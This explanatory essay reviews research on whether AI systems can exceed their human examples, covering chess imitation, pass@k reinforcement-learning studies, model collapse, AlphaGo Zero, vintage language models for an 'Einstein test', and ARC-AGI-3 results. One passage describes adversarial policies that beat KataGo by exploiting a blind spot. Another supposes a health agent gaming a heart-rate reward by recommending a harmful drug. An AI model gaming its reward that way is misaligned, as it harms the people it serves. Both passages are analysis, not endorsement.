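Avestimehr and colleagues argue that human experts are especially valuable when the system gets stuck. They show that when discoveries are rare, an expert multiplies their number by roughly the product of three factors, for guidance on where to search, checking, and the expert's own ideas. If guidance makes new truths ten times as common among the candidates, checking raises the acceptance of true results from 50% to 80%, and the expert's own ideas add an eighth to the total, the system makes $10 \times 1.6 \times 1.125 = 18$ times as many discoveries. Guidance is the largest factor in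 this example, but the mathematics requires only that it come from a source whose probabilities differ from the system's own. Another machine with different training could also provide it.

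## Experiments that weaken or remove the human examples

Proofs about idealised learners leave open how much a real system depends on the people it learned from. Researchers have investigated this by using weaker teachers, replacing further examples with rewards, training on the output of other models, and removing human examples altogether.

### Weak teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues limited the quality of the examples. They took about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game, without the rules or a board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its settings.

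A model that imitates $k$ players perfectly gives move $y$ in position $x$ the average of their probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

If it draws its moves in these proportions, its average result is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ changes this by favouring the most probable move. A program usually applies the temperature by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

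Suppose three players each find the right move 40% of the time. If each makes a different blunder the rest of the time, the model gives the right move 40% of the time and each blunder 20%. If all three make the same blunder, the model gives that blunder 60% of the time.

| Temperature | Right move, players blunder differently | Right move, players share one blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
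| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

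The third model did not surpass its 1500-rated teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and found that moves in common positions varied less in its training games. Random mistakes may account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but probably not for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The diversity explanation is plausible but rests on three datasets. Both successful models finished near 1500, so perhaps a small model playing without a board could not get much further whatever games it learned from.

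The experiment shows that a model can outperform its teachers using only ideas they already had. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, and warn against treating their result as evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Rewards after human examples

Reinforcement learning on a language model keeps all the human text that trained the base model, but adds rewards for correct answers instead of more examples to imitate. Much of the dispute over whether this creates new abilities depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

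$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers do not know $p$, so they collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%.

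Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

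| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues tested a base model and a reinforcement-trained version of it on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. The base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, well above the base model's, as one would expect if the limit comes from the examples.

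Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among the hardest AIME problems each model had solved, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six that they could judge, and for four of the trained model's six. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same overall pattern. Guessing alone therefore does not explain the result, though it probably inflates some of the figures.

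Their evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's solutions is weaker. They measured the probability the base model assigned to those solutions, but for only two AIME problems.

### Longer training

One could object that the training was too short. ProRL, a project whose developers included NVIDIA researchers, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and claimed to have expanded what it could solve. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a team that included four of ProRL's authors compared ProRL's models with the model they were trained from, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on most questions.

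The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the earlier ProRL model answered 96% correctly at the first attempt and its starting model only 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the earlier ProRL model stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed. On leg-counting puzzles, it led 28% to 4% at the first attempt but trailed 30% to 40% after 1,024 attempts.

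The 48 gains contradict the strongest form of the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, at least in the practical sense that the trained model solved problems that were previously out of reach. But a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700, so the starting model might have solved some of the 48 with more attempts. Rare verifier errors also matter more as the number of attempts grows.

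Wu and colleagues also trained copies of the same model in two ways, using the same problems. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on four of six tests, while imitating worked solutions reduced it on none. Further training therefore does not inevitably cause these losses.

### Gains hidden by losses

In 2026 another team proposed an explanation for these losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that standard training spends most of its effort on problems the model can already solve. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and this reflects its true success rate, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is

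$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-15}.$$

Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's probability on a few approaches and make others too rare to appear. Early successes crowd out other solutions, much as they do in the mathematical model of Avestimehr and colleagues.

In one of Chen's runs, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it later stopped solving a larger number.

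Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The usual calculation gives no training signal in that case, so they gave every wrong answer a negative reward, which made it less probable and left more probability for other answers, including the right one. The training raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, although the model received no correct answers to copy.

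They developed this into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. Its clearest gain was on the 2025 AIME, where pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, only three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 rose by less than half a point or not at all. So the method largely prevents the losses, but these results are modest evidence for new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found, in one family of models, that a protective method's advantage came mostly from not losing problems the base model could solve.

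### Selecting, improving and inventing methods

Researchers rarely know everything a model's training text contained, so they can't tell whether it invented a method by counting the problems it solves. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a small model had seen by teaching it the methods. They used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock does at 12, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result.

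One group of models learned to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards, and a third saw both methods in random order. All three got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. None of the models developed a new method, and those that knew only one levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards). Those that knew both soon exceeded 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem.

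This is good evidence that rewards can select and improve methods a model has learned from examples, but weaker evidence that they cannot produce new ones. The model was small, and a model that already earns the reward half the time has little pressure to find a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) tested for new methods more directly, using mathematics problems that required a different strategy from the ones practised. Reinforcement learning improved the practised skills, but accuracy on these problems stayed near zero in most cases.

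Improving old skills can nevertheless have large effects. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how success becomes exponentially less likely as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Given 256 attempts, the model is now almost certain to solve a problem it would almost never have solved before, although it has learned no new kind of step. If a research problem needs only known steps in an unusually long sequence, carrying out those steps more reliably may be enough to solve it.

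Some of the disagreement also comes from choosing different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only when the original training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were just beyond the model's ability. Standard mathematics tests often don't meet the first condition. Supplying worked solutions for problems near the model's limit, as Cai and colleagues did, is one way to meet the second.

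Studies of the models' internals also conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent at the start of training and grew steadily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's answers but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since the two studies looked for different things. A new internal feature is also not necessarily a new method.

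A base model rarely rules out any text completely, so a useful test is whether it produces a correct answer within a practical number of attempts to generate and check. By that standard, reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems, but with ordinary training recipes, the model often loses the ability to solve more problems than it gains. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, Chen's had about seven billion and Krishnamurthy's had 1.5 billion. Their results may not hold for the much larger training runs behind the leading commercial models.

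### Machine teachers

A model trained on another model's output learns from human examples only indirectly, and each further generation is more removed from them. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts how Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that repeating this process leads to model collapse. Rare content is particularly vulnerable. If one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain idiom, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never use the idiom, so later models cannot learn it from that model's output.

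Errors can also accumulate across generations of models. A simple model could consist of one number, its estimate of people's average height, and generate new heights scattered around that number. If each generation learns only from $n$ heights generated by the last, it adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the heights. After $t$ generations the variance of the total error is $t\sigma^2/n$, so the typical error after 100 generations is ten times as large as after the first.

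If every generation keeps all the earlier data, including the original measurements, the newest batch makes up only $1/t$ of the total in generation $t$. Its error then moves the estimate by only $1/t$ as much, and the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The typical error never exceeds 1.3 times its original size, however many generations follow.

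Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), proved that the error has a limit of this kind in a simple mathematical setting. They also trained larger models of several types and sizes. Performance deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when the output accumulated alongside the original data. Accumulation is probably the more realistic case, since people are unlikely to delete all the old text on the internet.

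Researchers still disagree about whether keeping real data in the training set prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one group that found collapse even with a mixture of real and generated data, and another that argues that accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if training includes too little fresh real data.

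Part of this dispute may be about what counts as collapse. In the height example, accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the final estimate is still worse than the first, and no amount of generated data improves it. Keeping human examples can preserve what they contained, but to learn more, a system needs information from another source, such as new measurements or a verifier.

### No human examples

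AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from human games of Go, then improved through self-play. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero had the rules but no human games. It started by playing at random and eventually won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

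AlphaGo Zero also trained on its own output, but two sources of new information kept it from merely copying itself. In each position a neural network gives every move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and predicts the winner with a number $v$. A search then looks ahead through possible replies and produces usually better probabilities, $\pi(a)$. When the game ends, the rules determine the true result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the adjustable values from growing too large, training reduces

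$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a).$$

The first part corrects the network's predictions using real results, and the second moves its choices towards those of the search. The improved network then guides a better search, which gives the network better choices to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better design, so the 100–0 result does not measure the harm done by human examples. For a fairer comparison, its developers trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught one but played worse. In Go, human examples were unnecessary for superhuman play, and accurate imitation was a poor substitute for learning from results. People still supplied the rules, the learning method and the choice of game.

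Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may not repeat this success. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, and so it has to start from human text to produce anything sensible. The difference in rewards may matter just as much. When two programs play Go at random, the game still ends and one of them wins. A program that prints random words will almost never produce a proof, so it has nothing to learn from. Human text makes the first successes likely enough to occur, but it also influences what the model tries later.

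### What players learned from the programs

Players might have had little to learn from AlphaZero if it had only calculated faster than people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied decades of professional Go games and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Previously unseen moves also became more common and were more often good. Players studied with the new programs during these years, so the programs are the most likely cause, but a historical comparison cannot rule out other changes in training.

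Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether human experts could learn from AlphaZero. They developed a method for extracting chess concepts from it and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied examples and became better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may have had knowledge that human players lacked but could learn.

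The sample was only four grandmasters, who might have improved through practice alone. If the conclusion is right, though, people had missed ideas during centuries of play that they could understand once shown them. Missing those ideas would reflect how people had explored the game and would not be evidence of cognitive closure. The experiment covered only concepts that Schut and colleagues could extract and present, so AlphaZero may also have had concepts that nobody could learn.

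### Gaps in superhuman play

A program can beat every human champion and still make mistakes that a much weaker player would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they did not play Go well in general. Their best-known strategy was to let KataGo surround some of their stones with a large ring of its own, then capture the ring. KataGo recognized too late that the ring was in danger.

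The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, which suggests that they share a weakness. Human experts could also learn the attack and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

Self-play probably helps to explain the gap. A program that practises against strong versions of itself mostly sees positions that strong play produces, and it gets no reward for handling positions that never arise. Its skill generalises to new games against ordinary opponents, but much less well to games against an opponent who deliberately seeks out strange positions. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a system has learned a principle that holds everywhere. This matters for discovery because a researcher exploring new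 territory will often meet cases unlike those in training.

KataGo beats strong human players in normal games, and people have blind spots too, so the attack does not show that the program's strength is an illusion. But removing the human examples still left it limited by its experience, with the gaps in its own games replacing the habits of human players.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. This extends Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" argument. He held that the biggest advances in AI had come from general learning methods with a great deal of computing power, not from building in human insight, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. AlphaGo Zero is perhaps the best example. Yue and colleagues also see a possible way past the base model's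 limits in agents that interact repeatedly with an environment, because the results of their actions could teach them things that were not in their training text.

Go suits this approach unusually well because a program can play millions of games and the rules determine every winner. Proof checkers provide a similarly reliable reward, but a program may fail to prove a hard theorem in any practical number of attempts. Chen's negative rewards help somewhat by making failed answers less probable, but they don't indicate which of the remaining answers is closest to being right.

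Outside games and mathematics, the reward may also measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton suggest resting heart rate as the measure for a health plan, but an agent rewarded only for lowering it might recommend a drug that slows the heart without making the person fitter. Adding blood pressure, sleep and reported pain would make the reward harder to exploit, but somebody would have to decide how much each one counts. Human judgement would still influence the agent through the choice of measurements, even if nobody scored its individual answers.

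A delay in getting results can be as serious a problem as the choice of measurement. If an agent waits six months to learn whether each health plan worked, it completes 20 rounds of trial and correction in ten years. It can test many plans at once on different people, but it must still wait six months for results before correcting them. A simulation would be faster, but the agent would also learn the simulation's mistakes about the human body.

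## Tests on knowledge and problems absent from the training data

A language model that explains relativity correctly was almost certainly trained on an explanation of it. To test whether a system can work something out for itself, researchers need problems whose answers were not in its training data. They can train it only on text from before a discovery, give it data from an artificial world, or have it play a game that was not in its training data.

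### The Einstein test

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) cite a question from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915? If one did, it would refute Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make that jump. The Einstein test, a more detailed proposal from May 2026, turns the idea into a procedure:

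1. The developers give a testing team the system's design and training method.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge available before it, leaving out everything later. The system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time were facing.
4. The system can ask for experimental results. The experts supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was not feasible then, the system can design its own approach, and the experts must have it carried out.

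The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. It fails if it stops without an answer or keeps giving a wrong one. The fourth step lets the system draw on more than old records, unlike a machine trained only on William Farr's cholera figures.

Several decisions remain open, including how much time and computing the system may use and how many discoveries it must repeat. A system that passed would then take a second version of the test, in which it receives all current knowledge and must make a new breakthrough.

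### Leaks, hints and hindsight

Old text is hard to separate from new text. A book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. If even one token in 100,000 came from later documents, a collection of 260 billion tokens would contain 2.6 million modern ones. That is enough for about twenty books, and a single textbook among them could contain the answer to a test problem.

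Testers can also give away the answer in how they word the problem. One question suggested for the Einstein test is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Physicists in 1905 had not measured this effect. It was a consequence of Einstein's theory, and experiments confirmed it only decades later. A system given this question would already know that time can pass at different rates, which was perhaps the hardest part to think of.

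A fairer prompt would describe an experiment such as the one Michelson and Morley ran in 1887. They split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths and looked for the small differences in travel time they expected if the Earth was moving through the ether, but found no sign of the expected effect. According to Asimov Press, many physicists, including Michelson, concluded that something was hiding the ether's effects. A tester who provides this result and asks for a new theory has already decided that the ether explanation is inadequate.

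Choosing test problems because they led to breakthroughs is another form of hindsight. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted orbit. They later explained Mercury's drift the same way, but were wrong. A system that proposed a new theory of gravity for every anomaly would pass a test based on Mercury but be wrong about Uranus. Testers could guard against this by including problems that the existing theory eventually solved, without saying which ones they are.

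### Models trained on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Enthusiasts can afford to make small ones. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a model with 340 million parameters (adjustable values) on pre-1900 text for about 80 dollars.

Michael Hla has built larger models designed around the history of physics. The training data for one ends at 1900, and for another, *GPT-1905*, just before Einstein published special relativity. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens from digitised books and newspapers. According to its description, that data covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon.

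That makes the model suitable for an Einstein test in one respect, but it has two serious handicaps. It can process only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, while Einstein's first paper on relativity ran to about 30 printed pages. It was also trained only on English text, and many of the papers that mattered most to Einstein were in German.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose this cutoff because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States.

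A rough way to compare training runs is to count six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, as in this table:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | 40 billion | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |

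Talkie used about 26 times as much computation as GPT-1905 but about a fifteenth as much as GPT-3, which was six years old when talkie appeared.

### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues first examined how well talkie could anticipate the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising the model found each one. If a description has $B$ bytes (roughly, characters) and the model gives its tokens the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its surprise per byte is

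$$S = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Small differences in $S$ correspond to large differences in probability. If $S$ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte, a 100-byte description becomes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less probable.

Surprise rose after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, as one would expect if talkie could partly predict the near future but not the distant future. But the measure combines surprise at events with surprise at words. A model that had rarely seen the word "television" would assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast, even if it could predict such an invention. A cleaner test would compare each true description with a false one in the same vocabulary, such as the same election with a different winner.

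The model's explicit forecasts were poor. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely, although its output also included a warning about smouldering animosities in Europe. The model also predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days by 2026, which was out of date even for 1930, because the liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in less than five days in 1929.

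The steamship forecast points to a general problem with vintage models. A model trained on everything written before 1931 also learns from books of the 1850s, so its usual answer may reflect the average of many decades. A physicist in 1905 knew the older theories too, but he could tell which ones his colleagues still took seriously. Testers could reduce this problem by putting papers from shortly before the cutoff in the prompt or giving text from that period more weight in training.

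### Learning to program without having seen a computer

In the most informative experiment with talkie, Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems in Python. Each prompt included other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. None of the models had been trained on text about digital computers, except for any that had leaked into the training data.

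The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes programs. They improved slowly but steadily with size, though every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, it computes

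$$y = (x + 5) \bmod 26,$$

where "mod 26" means that counting starts again after the last letter. Talkie had to write the function that decodes the message, and correctly produced

$$x = (y - 5) \bmod 26.$$

For example, the first function turns "y" into "d" and the second turns "d" back into "y".

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which undo what other functions do. They may be right, but the answer differs from the example by a single character, and the model had 100 attempts. If it copied the example each time and changed the plus sign to a minus sign in 1% of the copies, it would still have a 63% chance of getting the problem right at least once. Inverses that need several coordinated changes, such as undoing a multiplication followed by an addition, would provide better evidence.

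The method is still valuable despite that doubt, because a vintage model could have had almost no exposure to programs outside the examples in its prompt.

### The modern twin and the leaks

A vintage model may fail because it lacks later knowledge or because it is a poor model. To separate these causes, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same design and amount of computation. On average, the twin scored higher on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic.

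Some of the remaining gap probably comes from bad transcription. Programs that convert scanned pages into text make many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments, a model trained on their output achieved 30% of the performance of a model trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training data must exclude.

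Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, yet they found that later information had leaked into their own. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The larger version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leaks hardly affect the programming test, but they would seriously weaken any claim that talkie had predicted an event of the 1940s.

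Modern influence also entered when the developers trained talkie for conversation. They began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to generate practice conversations. After this training, the smaller talkie model answered in bulleted lists. An Einstein test should therefore use the base model, or a version that learned conversation only from old text.

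Other developers have focused on keeping modern influence out of historical language models. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, describes one whose training data stops at 1913. If asked what a computer is, such a model should answer that it is a person who performs calculations.

### Why a small model's failure shows little

If a vintage model receives every clue Einstein had and produces nonsense, it may be unable to invent a new theory, or it may simply be unable to follow an argument of several pages. A model of talkie's size has trouble with both. Testing its modern twin is a useful check. If the twin has read about relativity and still cannot use the theory to solve a new problem, the vintage model's failure is not evidence of a specific inability to invent.

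A larger model may also succeed just by making fewer mistakes at each step, which matters a lot in a long chain of reasoning. A small model's success would be much more informative if the testers had ruled out leaks and hints.

The obvious response is to train larger vintage models. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but there appear to be no published results from it yet. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

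A common rule of thumb is that training uses computation efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is exactly talkie's ratio. At that ratio, a trillion tokens would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters. FineWeb alone contains about 15 trillion tokens. Wilkowski writes that large enough historical collections are still not available in a usable form, and an earlier cutoff date leaves less text to collect. Nobody can therefore run Hassabis's experiment today with a model as capable as the best modern ones. Developers could train on the old text many times or add artificial exercises in logic and mathematics, but they would have to keep later physics out of the exercises.

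### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by generating data from a world whose laws they already know. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position accurately. They then asked whether it had also learned what Newton discovered, that the sun pulls on a planet with a force

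$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, $M$ and $m$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and $r$ is the distance between them.

To test whether the model represented forces, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A model that already represented forces should have learned this easily, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described the predicted forces. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for predicting positions but not forces.

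This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that such a model could not find the law, because its training hardly required it. A planet circling one sun follows an ellipse with the sun at a known point. Three positions determine that ellipse, and the rest of the path can then be calculated without considering force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits this way decades before Newton explained them.

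In a 2026 follow-up, Ziming Liu and colleagues had the model predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the earlier positions it received. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force.

The equations show why the restriction helps. If $x_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then Newton's law gives approximately

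$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,x_t}{|x_t|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the sun's pull. A model given only two positions has too few points to fit the ellipse, so it does best by learning something equivalent to the third term.

The original failure was therefore not a limit on this general type of model. But Liu and colleagues knew which restriction to try because they knew Newton's answer, which worked rather like a hint in the Einstein test. An AI system facing unknown physics would have to find a useful restriction itself, perhaps by trying many and keeping those whose predictions held up in new situations, such as a planetary system with two suns.

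### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can discover the rules of turn-based games by playing them without instructions. A player must find out what each action does, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each game, the organisers take the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person completes a level in $h$ actions and the machine needs $a$, the machine's score for the level is

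$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. The formula penalises blind trial and error heavily, so a low score can mean that a system solved the level inefficiently or never solved it.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game using software that people had written for that game, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar game with the same software.

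The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the organisers' later review of 160 attempts by two newer models. The models often identified what single actions did but failed to combine these facts. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. Because of their training data, the models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted actions on the wrong rules.

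Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first of these models whose developers could have known the format of the games during training. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that some of its gain came from training on similar games, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what it was trained on.

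### One model with two scores

On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

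ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for several settings, which control how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

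More reasoning helped Astra a great deal with the Standard harness, where it lost most of its earlier thinking, but hardly at all with the adapter, where it kept that thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. With the Standard harness, it probably spent much of its effort working out again what it had already understood.

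The same issue had affected GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.3% when the company retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Reports compared this with the official score of 7.8%, but that would be nearly a fivefold increase, not the tripling in the title, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

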